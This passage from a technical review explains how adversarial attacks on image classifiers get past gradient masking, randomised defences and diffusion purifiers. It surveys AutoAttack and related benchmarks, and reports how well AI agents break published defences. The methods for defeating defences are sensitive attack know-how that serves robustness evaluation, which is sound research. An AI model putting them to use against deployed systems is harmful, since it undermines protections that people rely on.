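With logits of 110, 0 and −10 for a correctly classified image, DLR is −110/120, or about −0.92. Dividing all the logits by 10 gives −11/12, the same value, so rescaling the logits cannot affect the attack. The Carlini-Wagner objective, which is the difference between the correct class's logit and the largest other logit, also avoids the vanishing factor p(wrong), but it depends on the logits' scale. Across the models that Croce and Hein tested in ℓ∞, accuracy under attack was up to 21 points higher with the Carlini-Wagner objective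 than with DLR, and never more than 5 points lower.

Yu and colleagues keep the cross-entropy loss but rescale the logits at every step. An earlier version of their method set the gap between the two highest logits to 1. The new version uses the gap t that minimises the worst relative rounding error. With two classes, this means maximising t/(1 + e^t), which peaks at about t = 1.28. The peak is less than 4% above the value at t = 1, so the earlier choice was already close to optimal in this simple case. On three datasets, they report stronger attacks than with unscaled cross-entropy, the Carlini-Wagner objective or DLR.

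Momentum doesn't solve the problem of vanishing gradients. MI-FGSM normalises each new gradient and adds it to a running sum, which stays at zero if every gradient is zero (provided the code adds a small constant to avoid dividing by zero). If the first few gradients give a useful direction and later ones vanish, momentum keeps the attack moving in that direction, which may take it across a flat region. But it can't supply a direction that no gradient has indicated. The attack that left Pang and colleagues' network at 89.48% accuracy already included a momentum term.

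### Non-differentiable steps and substitute gradients

Many defences process the image before passing it to the classifier. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 32 (out of 255) to erase small changes. A tiny change to the input almost never changes the rounded value, so the derivative of the rounding step is zero nearly everywhere, which hides the gradient from an attacker. But an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can still raise a value from 106 to 114, and rounding turns that change of 8 into a change of 32, from 96 to 128.

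Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers wanted to break the linear behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples.

Athalye and colleagues attack such defences with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). If g is the processing step and f the classifier, the attacker

1. computes f(g(x)) and the loss as usual, with the real g;
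2. computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the classifier's input, at g(x);
3. carries it back to the image as if g were a smooth function that resembles it.

The identity function is a good enough substitute for a step that leaves the image almost unchanged, such as rounding or JPEG compression. The attacker then uses the gradient from step 2. For thermometer encoding, Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump from 0 to 1 with a ramp.

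BPDA must use its substitute only in the backward pass. Using it in the forward pass too made the attack fail completely against one defence and many times weaker against another, because it was then attacking a different model. The published test of the HGD denoiser had a similar flaw, since the attack left out the denoiser altogether. BPDA's gradients are slightly wrong, so it often needs more steps than an ordinary attack.

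BPDA also works when the processing step g is differentiable in principle but too long to differentiate in practice. PixelDefend uses a generative model to replace an image with a more probable one nearby. The gradient through this process vanishes, and its developers dismissed an attack on the whole system as too difficult, but BPDA does not need that gradient. Against such defences, an attacker can also search only among images that g leaves unchanged. If h turns a code z into an image with g(h(z)) = h(z), the attacker can optimise z without differentiating g.

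### Randomness

Some defences transform the image at random before classifying it. Xie and colleagues proposed one that resizes and pads the image, as the DI attack also does. The gradient for one random transformation shows how to fool the model under that transformation, but the model may apply a different one next time.

Expectation over transformation (EOT) attacks the average loss over all draws t. Because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients,

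∇ (average of L(t(x))) = average of ∇L(t(x))

the attacker can estimate it by computing several gradients with fresh draws at each step. Suppose that the gradient for some pixel value is +1 in 60% of draws and −1 in 40%. A single draw gives the right sign 60% of the time. The average of 25 draws gives it about 85% of the time, and the average of 101 draws about 98%.

Xie and colleagues had tested their defence against a small fixed set of resizing patterns and called an attack over many more patterns computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack using expectation over transformation (EOT). They also attacked stochastic activation pruning, a defence that switches off neurons at random. Its developers had tested it with a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues fixed a numerical error that made the gradients explode and averaged ten gradients per step, which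 reduced the defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255).

Momentum should help a little against a randomised defence, since it adds up gradients from different random draws. But a ten-step attack collects only ten draws, each at a different version of the image, whereas Croce and Hein averaged gradients over 20 draws at every step when they attacked randomised models. One of these models, by Yang and colleagues, had a reported accuracy of 52.8%, which fell to 26.3% under their attack.

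With a randomised model, a tester also has to decide what counts as an error. Athalye and colleagues found that Xie and colleagues' defence failed even when they counted only images that the model misclassified ten times out of ten. Many attackers need only one error. If a model misclassifies an altered image 20% of the time, an attacker who can submit it ten times has an 89% chance of causing at least one error.

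### Gradients that mislead

A gradient can also be nonzero and free of noise but still not help an attacker. *Auto-ART* cites a 2024 paper on imbalanced gradients, which can arise when a loss has two parts and one dominates. The Carlini-Wagner objective has two parts because an attacker can raise the logit of a wrong class or lower that of the true class.

Suppose that the true logit leads the wrong one by 6 and that the attacker may change one pixel value by up to 8 steps in either direction. Each step up lowers the true logit by 5, but only between one step below the original value and one step above it. Outside that range the true logit is constant. Each step down raises the wrong logit by 2 throughout. The first effect is stronger at the start, so the attack moves up one step, which reduces the lead to 3. Another step up would only lower the wrong logit and increase the lead again, so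 the attack gets stuck there. Eight steps down would have raised the true logit by 5 and the wrong one by 16, causing a misclassification. An attacker can find this solution by first following the gradient of the wrong logit alone.

Masking can also appear by accident in a widely used training method. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that minimises

cross-entropy on the clean image + β · (largest divergence between the outputs for the clean and the altered image)

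Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained networks on CIFAR-100 with identical settings and different random seeds. Two of the runs gave these accuracies:

| Run | Clean | PGD, ten steps | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.6% | 24.4% | 24.3% | 20.3% |
| Unstable | 55.9% | 28.7% | 12.2% | 10.4% |

A developer who used PGD to choose between the two networks would pick the second, which has about half the robust accuracy of the first. Square Attack, which uses random search instead of gradients, exposed most of the difference.

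The problem was common at some settings. With β = 3, a batch size of 256 and a learning rate of 0.1, seven of ten runs were at least 8 points more accurate under PGD than under Square Attack. With β = 1 every run was affected, and with β = 6 at most one in ten was. Li and colleagues trace the problem to the second term of the loss, which rewards the network for giving similar outputs to clean and attacked images. The network can achieve this by becoming hard to attack with gradients. In some epochs, the unstable network was more accurate on attacked training images than on clean ones. Researchers had already abandoned a similar method, logit pairing, because it could cause masking. The original TRADES network for CIFAR-10 seems to be only slightly affected, since Croce and Hein measured 53.08% accuracy under attack where its developers had reported 56.43%.

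To detect masking during training, Li and colleagues use the first-order stationary condition (FOSC). For the image x′ at which an attack stopped, it is

FOSC = maximum over allowed images u of (u − x′) · ∇L(x′)

The first-order stationary condition (FOSC) uses the gradient at the adversarial image x′ to estimate how much further the attack could increase the loss. A high value means that the attack stopped before it converged. When the value exceeds a threshold, the training procedure adds random noise to the training images, which is meant to return the network to normal. However, FOSC would not detect gradients that vanish because a network's logits are huge, since it is zero whenever the gradient is zero.

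### Warning signs and attacks without gradients

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that an attack is failing because of the gradient:

- **A one-step attack does better than an iterative one.** More steps should never hurt a working attack, so the iterative attack has probably got stuck.
- **A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.** Attacks transferred from an ordinary adversarially trained network reduced the accuracy of one thermometer-encoded network to 67%, while the developers' white-box attack had left 80%.
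- **A very large budget does not give 100% success.** With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, and no classifier can be right about all of them.
- **Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.** They suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget.
- **A larger budget does not increase success.** Any change that a small budget allows is also available under a larger one.

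These signs show that something is wrong with the attack, but the model may not be masking its gradients. For example, the accuracy of an undefended Inception v3 under FGSM stayed level over a wide range of perturbation budgets because one long step is a poor attack.

The absence of all five signs doesn't prove that a model is free of gradient obfuscation either. Athalye and colleagues warned that their list might not cover every case, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) report in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that it became common to treat the list as a sufficient test, and they show that it isn't one. They study defences that inject random noise into the network. Noise can weaken an attack without stopping it, and the attack may still improve with more steps and larger budgets and eventually reach 100% success.

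Attacks that use no gradients are a useful check on gradient attacks. Square Attack changes random square patches of the image and keeps a change if it brings the model closer to an error. On Pang and colleagues' network, it left 35.82% accuracy, far below the 89.48% left by the attack on cross-entropy. On a network by Xiao and colleagues, with a reported accuracy of 52.4%, it left 20.44%, while the best gradient attack in the comparison left 32.34%. Random search is weaker than gradient attacks when gradients guide the attack well. On Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, Square Attack left 53.10% accuracy, while the best gradient attack left 44.28%.

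Defenders can mislead these attacks too. A defence called Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA) alters the scores that a model reports but never its predicted label. In its first version, if the true class leads by L, the attacker sees a lead of

2⌊L/τ⌋τ + τ − L

where τ is a constant and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With τ = 4, a true lead of 5 appears as 7 and a true lead of 4.5 as 7.5. An attacker who is making progress therefore seems to be losing ground. The obvious answer is to maximise the reported lead instead of minimising it, so a later version mixes rising and falling stretches. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, defeated this as well, with an attack that reverses direction whenever it stops making progress. On ImageNet, accuracy under attack fell from 61.7% to 41.5%.

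AAA leaves every prediction unchanged, so the defended model has the same adversarial examples and the same robust accuracy as the undefended one. This is also true of the defence that Fu and colleagues propose in its place. At most, the two defences make adversarial examples harder to find for an attacker who sees only the model's scores.

### Adaptive attacks and the re-evaluations

BPDA, EOT and the direction-reversing search all depend on knowing what the defence does. Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one designed after the defence is fully specified, using knowledge of the defence and limited only by the threat model. If the defender then changes the defence, the attacker must design a new attack. Athalye and colleagues compare a final adaptive attack to a final test on data the developers have not used before.

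They also recommend combining the results of several attacks image by image. If two attacks each fool a model on a different half of the images, each alone suggests an accuracy of 50%, but together they show that it is 0%.

Adaptive attacks have overturned many published claims. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. A detector rejects suspicious images rather than trying to classify them correctly, so an adaptive attacker has to fool both the detector and the classifier with the same image.

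Athalye and colleagues then examined the defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially, each within the threat model that its developers had chosen. Some of the results were:

| Defence | Obstacle | Remedy | Accuracy reported | Accuracy left |
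|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Step function | BPDA | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | Step function | BPDA | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | Randomness | EOT | 32.8% | 0% |
| Rebuilding the image from patches of clean images, and similar steps | Both of these | BPDA and EOT | over 60% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Long computation | BPDA | 46% | 9% |

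The datasets and budgets differ, so the rows are not comparable. Mądry and colleagues' network, which used adversarial training alone, kept 47% accuracy, more than the network that combined it with thermometer encoding kept at the same budget. Athalye and colleagues suggest that the combination did worse because its developers had trained it against a weak attack designed for the encoding, which left it vulnerable to a stronger one.

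Athalye and colleagues only partly broke Defense-GAN, which replaces a handwritten digit with the closest image that a generator can produce. They found adversarial examples among the generator's own images, which a perfect version of the defence would pass on unchanged. The real version finds the closest image only approximately, and this imprecision protected it on 55% of images. The two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients were both forms of adversarial training, and they could not show that either was less robust than claimed.

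After this, more developers ran adaptive attacks on their own defences. According to *AutoDojo* (2026), Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen such defences in 2020. A defence can therefore survive its developers' adaptive attack without being robust. The developers may lack the skill or motivation to break their own work, and an attack can be adaptive but weak. Tramèr and colleagues also advised attackers to study a defence's code instead of the paper, which describes it imperfectly.

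*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. Researchers tend to choose targets that they expect to break, so this count is not a failure rate. The ICLR study comes closest to providing one, because it covered every eligible defence at one conference.

### Diffusion purification

Diffusion purifiers combine several of these obstacles. DiffPure adds noise to an image and then removes it in dozens of steps, each a pass through a large network. The result is random, and computing the full gradient needs more memory than is usually available. Many defenders therefore tested with BPDA. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) reports that most of them considered it the strongest adaptive attack.

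When computing gradients, BPDA usually replaces the purifier with the identity function, which is a poor approximation of a diffusion purifier. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that blurring and JPEG compression leave clean images nearly unchanged, but diffusion purifiers alter their structure considerably. The gradient at the diffusion-purified image is therefore a poor guide to how to change the original.

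Later attacks compute the real gradient. *DiffAttack* (2023) splits the computation into segments to save memory and adds a loss that disturbs the intermediate images. It outperformed earlier adaptive attacks by a large margin. *ADBM* (2024) still judged the adaptive tests of DiffPure insufficient. It used PGD with the full gradient, many random draws and many steps, and saved memory by recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them. DiffHammer, a 2024 attack cited in *Auto-ART*, again cast doubt on the robustness of diffusion purification.

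Some of the robustness that remains comes from the randomness itself. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) considers an attacker who knows the random draws in advance, and concludes that the defence mostly evades attacks and lacks the ability to remove adversarial changes. *Shared Vulnerabilities* also finds that purification rarely restores the model's original response. However, an attacker would not normally know the draws, and in the threat model of Athalye and colleagues the attacker knows only their distribution. Robustness that depends on unpredictable draws can therefore be real under that threat model, unlike the apparent robustness of a network with huge logits. It is still hard to measure, because an attack may fail only because it averaged over too few draws.

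In 2025 Kassis and colleagues introduced DiffBreak, an attack that makes smooth, low-frequency changes, which a denoiser is less likely to treat as noise. *TARO* (2026) reports that DiffBreak reduced two standard diffusion purifiers to 0.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10. DiffBreak keeps its images perceptually similar to the originals but does not keep the changes within an ℓ∞ or ℓ2 budget, so it does not refute a claim of robustness at 8/255. *TARO* also proposes a purifier that was substantially more robust to this attack, but the purifier's developers ran that test themselves. The history of such tests is a reason to wait for an independent attack before accepting the result.

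### AI agents as attackers

Adaptive attacks take expert time, so most defences never face one from an outsider. *AutoAdvExBench* measures whether AI agents could do this work. An agent receives a defence's code, 1,000 images and a limit on how much it may alter each image to fool the defence. The benchmark counts a defence as broken if its accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals.

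Carlini, Rando and colleagues collected the defences by searching 612,495 papers and selecting 211 that described sufficiently different defences and had public code. They could run the code from only 46 of these papers, which gave 51 implementations. They added 24 simplified defences from a self-study course on testing robustness.

The agent worked in four steps: run the defended model, make it differentiable, attack it with FGSM, and extend this to PGD. In the first version of the study, the best agent on real code was based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It completed these steps for 31, 22, 13 and 11 of the 51 real defences, respectively. Many failures were ordinary programming problems. For example, no agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow. Other failures came from gradient masking. In one case the agent got past a non-differentiable step by writing a custom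 gradient that returned the sum of the input pixels, which is not zero but gives no useful direction for an attack. The agent never found a way to fix obfuscated gradients.

The conference version, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), reports better results:

| Agent | Textbook-style defences broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
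| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The two Claude models did almost equally well on the simplified defences, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many of the real ones as the other model did, so success on simplified defences is a poor guide to success on research code.

The criterion for a break makes these percentages harder to interpret. Croce and Hein's study includes a CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 83.11% and a reported robust accuracy of 41.4%, just under half of its clean accuracy. An agent that only reproduced the developers' own result would have counted as breaking it. Mądry and colleagues' network has a clean accuracy of 87.14% and kept 44.04% under AutoAttack, just over half, so even a very good attacker might not break a network like it. Some implementations may also be simplified or badly configured, and Carlini, Rando and colleagues warn against treating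 a success as proof that the published defence fails.

The agents in these tests are well behind those of late 2026, and the benchmark's public archive, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, contains no runs by models newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The 37% figure is therefore probably too low for current agents. *Claudini* (2026) supports this with results from a neighbouring field, where AI agents developed white-box attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. If agents become equally good at attacking image classifiers, developers could have every new defence attacked adaptively before they publish it. Cost would hardly be an obstacle, since the 2025 tests cost $0.51 to $3.74 per defence.

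## Standard attack suites and leaderboards

The standard test depends on the claim. Researchers who propose a new transfer attack usually compare it with MI-FGSM. Most researchers who claim that a model resists white-box attacks now run AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that Croce and Hein introduced in 2020. AutoAttack does not include MI-FGSM, but two of its attacks are versions of APGD, which also uses momentum.

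### From lists of attacks to a fixed suite

Developers mostly take their attacks from public software libraries, several of which, including CleverHans and Torchattacks, offer MI-FGSM. Early benchmarks ran many such attacks. DeepSec tested 16 attacks on 13 models in 2019, and Yinpeng Dong, who had led the work on MI-FGSM, followed in 2020 with *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*. Both included momentum attacks. Cinà and colleagues note that DeepSec used one arbitrary perturbation budget and was strongly criticized for faults in its code. Dong's benchmark instead plotted accuracy against the perturbation budget ε, but readers had to compare the curves by eye.

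A long list of attacks can still make a weak test if they share a flaw, such as a loss whose gradient vanishes. A developer who picks a poor setting for an attack, such as the wrong step size, will also overestimate the model's robustness. Croce and Hein found that even papers that tried to follow the guidelines of Carlini and colleagues could make these mistakes. They designed AutoAttack to work on any defence without tuning, and proposed it as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

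AutoAttack has become the usual test of robustness. The toolkit described in *EasyRobust* (2025) no longer implements any other adversarial attack. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) tests defences with FGSM, PGD with 20 and 100 steps, a Carlini-Wagner attack and AutoAttack, but no separate momentum attack. For one defence in its comparison, accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 49.73% when an image counts as correct only if it withstands all four of the other attacks, and 48.10% under AutoAttack. Momentum attacks still appear in some white-box tests. *Mind Your Margin and Boundary* (2026) lists results for AutoAttack and for an attack labelled VMI, presumably VMI-FGSM.

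### APGD

PGD keeps the same step size throughout, however many steps the tester allows and whether or not the loss is still rising. Auto-PGD, or APGD, adjusts the step size itself. If η is the current step size and P moves an image to the nearest allowed one, each iteration in ℓ∞ is

z = P(xₖ + η · sign(∇L(xₖ)))

xₖ₊₁ = P(xₖ + 0.75 · (z − xₖ) + 0.25 · (xₖ − xₖ₋₁))

The first line is an ordinary PGD step. The second moves the current point three quarters of the way to z and adds a quarter of the previous movement.

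APGD has a much shorter memory than MI-FGSM. With μ = 1, MI-FGSM gives all past gradients equal weight, whereas in APGD a step from three iterations ago counts only 1/64 as much as the newest. APGD also takes the sign before it averages, so it moves a pixel value less when the gradient's sign varies between iterations. If the sign changes at every iteration and the value doesn't reach its limits, the size of each movement settles at 0.6η. MI-FGSM takes a full step unless its sum is exactly zero.

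The step size follows these rules:

1. It starts at 2ε, which is enough to carry a pixel value from one end of its allowed range to the other.
2. At certain checkpoints, APGD halves it if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. It also halves it if the step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint and the highest loss found so far has not risen since.
3. After halving, the attack continues from the best image found so far.

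The tester chooses only the number of steps. The first checkpoint comes after 22% of them, and each later interval is three percentage points shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 6%. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At a budget of 8/255, eight halvings would reduce the step size from 16/255 to a sixteenth of 1/255. The attack explores the whole allowed set at first and searches more and more locally later.

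In the earlier one-pixel example, where the loss changes by 6k − k² and the budget is 8, four steps of MI-FGSM ended at k = 6 with no gain in loss. APGD goes from 0 to 8, then to −2, then to 3, where the loss peaks. It lands exactly there by luck, but it would return that point even if it moved away again, because it keeps the best image instead of the last.

Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD, with and without momentum and with step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε. Every attack had 100 steps and five restarts. The version that most often did best used momentum and a step size of ε/4. Average accuracy under attack over 43 models was:

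| Loss | PGD with momentum | APGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

APGD also beat the best of the six versions on 32 of the 43 models with cross-entropy, 37 with the Carlini-Wagner loss and 35 with DLR. Most of the exceptions were models on which a step size of 2ε worked best. PGD with such large steps is close to a random search, so its success suggests that the gradients of these models were misleading.

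Replacing cross-entropy lowered average accuracy under attack by four to five points, while replacing PGD with APGD lowered it by only one or two. Both attacks used the same momentum weight, so APGD's advantage comes from its step sizes and its returns to the best point found. In longer runs of 1,000 steps on handwritten digits, PGD without momentum reached a much lower loss and left accuracy higher than PGD with momentum. But APGD can work without momentum, as its version for ℓ1 budgets does.

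### The DLR loss

The difference of logits ratio (DLR), which exposed the network of Pang and colleagues, stays the same not only when a defender rescales the logits but also when the defender adds a constant to all of them. Suppose every logit z becomes az + b, with a > 0. Subtracting one logit from another removes b, and dividing one difference by another removes a. If z(y) is the true logit, z(j) the highest wrong one, and z(1) and z(3) the highest and third-highest of all, then

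−[(az(y) + b) − (az(j) + b)] / [(az(1) + b) − (az(3) + b)] = −[z(y) − z(j)] / [z(1) − z(3)]

The right-hand side is DLR. If its denominator used the second-highest logit, the ratio would be −1 for every correctly classified image, because the true logit is the highest and z(j) is the second-highest. The ratio's gradient would then be zero.

With the third-highest logit in its denominator, DLR lies between −1 and 0 for a correctly classified image and is positive only for a misclassified one. If the true class has a logit of 5 and the others have logits of 3 and 1, DLR is −0.5. If the others are both 3, DLR is −1, although the Carlini-Wagner loss is −2 in both cases. DLR is therefore higher for images on which one wrong class has a higher logit than the other wrong classes.

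AutoAttack uses a targeted version, which aims at a chosen class t:

−[z(y) − z(t)] / [z(1) − (z(3) + z(4))/2]

Averaging the third- and fourth-highest logits keeps the loss from becoming constant when the target class t is the third-highest class. AutoAttack runs this targeted version once for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the original image. CIFAR-10 has only nine wrong classes, so all of them are targeted. On 35 of 36 CIFAR and ImageNet models, the nine targeted runs reduced accuracy more than five untargeted runs did. The largest difference was 12.5 points.

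Targeted runs are slow, though. *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, 2026) proposes an untargeted attack that takes its initial gradient from cross-entropy and then switches to DLR. The best variant adds a few early steps that push the image away from a class with a low logit. On one CIFAR-10 network, it left 67.44% accuracy after 275 seconds. Ordinary untargeted DLR left 68.23% in about the same time, and the targeted runs left 67.29% after 1,938 seconds. Al-Najjar and Jelasity suggest using their variants in AutoAttack. This would hardly change AutoAttack's results, because combined with the targeted runs, the new attack left 67.25% and the old one 67.27%. But the new attack would make a good quick test.

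### FAB, Square Attack and the complete suite

The other half of AutoAttack consists of two older attacks that fail in different circumstances from APGD.

| Attack | What it looks for | Information used | Amount of search |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD on cross-entropy | Highest loss within ε | Gradient | 1 run of 100 steps |
| APGD on targeted DLR | Highest loss within ε | Gradient | 9 runs of 100 steps |
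| FAB | Smallest change that causes an error | Gradients of the logits | 9 runs of 100 steps |
| Square Attack | An error within ε | Logits only | 1 run of 5,000 queries |

FAB, the fast adaptive boundary attack, is a minimum-norm attack. Like DeepFool, it repeatedly replaces the class boundary with a linear approximation and moves the image towards it. The tester then checks whether the change is within ε. The untargeted version needs the gradient of every logit at each step, which is impractical with the thousand classes of ImageNet. AutoAttack therefore uses a targeted version, which considers only the boundary between the true class and one other class. FAB does not use softmax probabilities, so very large logits do not make its gradient vanish.

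Square Attack, a random search over square patches, begins with squares that cover about 80% of the image and then shrinks them. It is useful against models whose output can change abruptly when the input changes slightly. Xiao and colleagues built such a network with a "k-winners-take-all" layer, which keeps only the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. FAB did not fool this network on any image the network had classified correctly. Square Attack reduced the network's accuracy to 20.44% with AutoAttack's settings. When Croce and Hein gave Square Attack twice as many queries and ten restarts, accuracy was only 8.0% on a sample of 500 images. AutoAttack's fixed settings can thus miss many adversarial examples, even when one of its attacks suits the model.

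AutoAttack runs four attacks one after another, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail. The amount of computation depends heavily on the model. Scionis and colleagues tested 13 models under ℓ∞ attacks and found that the average number of forward and backward passes per image ranged from 192 to 6,691.

### Retesting published defences

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack with the same settings on 49 published deterministic models. For 48 of them, accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the developers had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. The remaining model's accuracy was 0.03 points higher under AutoAttack than in its developers' evaluation, which had used 180 restarts of 200 steps each.

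Five of the CIFAR-10 results show how the attacks complement each other. (The budget was 8/255, or 0.031 for k-winners-take-all.)

| Defence | Reported | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with unlabelled data | 62.5% | 61.74% | 59.54% | 60.12% | 66.63% | 59.53% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
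| Adversarial interpolation training | 68.7% | 71.40% | 37.54% | 38.99% | 66.88% | 36.45% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 58.6% | 59.09% | 33.61% | 31.19% | 64.22% | 29.35% |
| k-winners-take-all | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

By the reported figures, the third defence was the best of the five and Mądry and colleagues' was the worst, but under AutoAttack their network comes second. Inflated figures had therefore obscured which ideas worked. The most robust defences in the study were all variations on adversarial training.

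Targeted DLR was the most reliable of the four attacks. It reduced accuracy below the reported figure for 45 of the 49 models, compared with 21 for cross-entropy. Model accuracy under targeted DLR was never more than 12 points higher than under the best single attack, while under cross-entropy it was up to 89 points higher. On handwritten digits, however, Square Attack did best, and the most robust network was one trained for certified robustness.

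For ordinary adversarial training, the rest of the suite adds little to APGD. Pan also found that FAB and Square Attack caused no further misclassifications on networks from single-step training. These two attacks make more difference on unusual defences, such as the last two in the table.

For randomised models, Croce and Hein used untargeted losses and expectation over transformation (EOT). AutoAttack again reduced accuracy below the reported figure in all nine tests, by more than 10 points in seven. The attack using cross-entropy loss was the most effective. It keeps lowering the model's confidence in the true class after the first error, which makes the error more likely to recur on the next random draw.

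Recent models still score higher accuracy under plain PGD than under AutoAttack. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested robust ImageNet classifiers with both attacks on the same 1,000 images. For eleven of them, accuracy was between 2.3 and 6.0 points lower under AutoAttack than under 100-step PGD. One network led another by 48.4% to 46.0% under PGD but trailed it by 42.4% to 43.1% under AutoAttack. This reversal is within sampling error, but it shows that a two-point lead under PGD is weak evidence of greater robustness.

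The choice of attack matters less for broad comparisons. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) used FGSM and PGD to compare training methods and network designs, and reached the same conclusions as with AutoAttack in nearly all cases. It also cites a criticism that AutoAttack alters images so much that a detector can easily spot them. Detectability could matter to a real attacker, but a claim of robustness within ε covers every change within ε, including easily detected ones.

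### AttackBench

AutoAttack dates from 2020, and later benchmarks have looked for stronger combinations. In *AttackBench*, their comparison of 102 attack implementations, Cinà and colleagues allowed each attack 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. They scored it by the area under its curve of accuracy against ε, relative to a curve made from the smallest change that any attack found for each image:

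optimality = (A − area under this attack's curve) / (A − area under the best curve)

Here A is the clean accuracy times the budget at which the best curve reaches zero. Suppose the smallest known changes average 8/255 and the largest of them is 20/255. An attack whose changes average 9/255, none of them above 20/255, scores (20 − 9)/(20 − 8), or about 92%.

Nearly all the top attacks normalise the gradient, and they usually reduce the step size over the iterations. Only a few use momentum or Adam, including APGD, whose two versions ranked first and second in ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10. The comparison, which did not include MI-FGSM, supports Croce and Hein's emphasis on step sizes, but it does not measure what momentum adds, since the attacks differ in many other ways.

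Different implementations of the same attack can also give very different results. For ℓ1 changes on CIFAR-10, the original APGD code scored 90.9%, while the version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox scored about 26%. By default, the toolbox restarts the attack from five random points instead of one, so it used up its passes before it could try smaller budgets. The extra restarts would do less harm in a test at one fixed budget. On ImageNet in ℓ∞, the original code scored 39.1% using the cross-entropy loss, and another library's version scored 97% using the DLR loss. A developer who reports that a model survived APGD should therefore state the code and settings used.

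### Adversarial Frontiers and robustness curves

AutoAttack gives accuracy at one budget. In *Adversarial Frontiers* (July 2026), Scionis and colleagues built sets of minimum-norm attacks that estimate the whole curve. Their pool includes a version of APGD that shrinks its budget after a success and expands it after a failure. Starting from an empty set, they repeatedly added whichever attack, or additional passes for an attack, most improved the average optimality score per pass. They chose the sets on 17 models and tested them on 13 others. With 12,000 passes per image, their set did at least as well as AutoAttack on this many of the 13:

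| Norm | Over the whole curve | At AutoAttack's usual budget |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 13 | 10 |
| ℓ2 | 12 | 13 |
| ℓ∞ | 10 | 5 |

The whole-curve comparison may slightly favour the new sets. Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack at ten budgets and joined the points with straight lines to get its curve. These lines lie above the true curve wherever it is convex, which makes AutoAttack look weaker than it is. In ℓ∞, the new sets led by less than one percentage point on every model where they beat AutoAttack.

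At the usual ℓ∞ budgets, AutoAttack left accuracy 0.2 points lower on average than the new sets did, with far fewer passes, so it remains the better choice for testing a claim such as "60% robust at 8/255". In ℓ2, the robust accuracy it reports can be several points too high. For one ImageNet model at a budget of 3, AutoAttack left 20.3% accuracy and the new set left 15.5%. But the new sets contain no attack like Square Attack, so they could miss masked gradients that AutoAttack would expose.

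The curves also change the rankings. When Scionis and colleagues varied the ℓ∞ budget on ImageNet, all ten models moved by at least two places. To avoid choosing one budget, they rank models by the area under the whole curve, as a share of the area for a hypothetical model combining the best result on each image. A network by Gowal and colleagues leads this ranking on CIFAR-10 in ℓ∞, with 87.7%. The same network is third under AutoAttack at 8/255, with 66.5% accuracy against 67.8% for two others. Its curve must therefore lie above theirs at some other budgets, probably larger ones, although Scionis and colleagues mention only one such ℓ∞ crossing, on ImageNet. In ℓ2, the network ranks sixteenth of twenty.

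The area under the curve gives weight to budgets that may not matter to a user, so the curve itself is more informative. Comparing curves can also save computation. More search can only lower a model's curve, so if a new model's curve after 4,000 passes is below an older model's curve after 12,000, the tester can stop.

### RobustBench and its records

RobustBench runs AutoAttack on submitted models and ranks them. Its maintainers consider adaptive attacks valuable but too slow and impossible to standardise. They argue that AutoAttack can estimate robustness accurately without adaptive attacks if the benchmark restricts which models may enter. A model must generally have nonzero gradients, use no randomness and contain no optimisation loop. These rules exclude many of the defences that had survived weak tests, as well as diffusion purifiers such as DiffPure, so the benchmark does not show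 whether those defences are robust.

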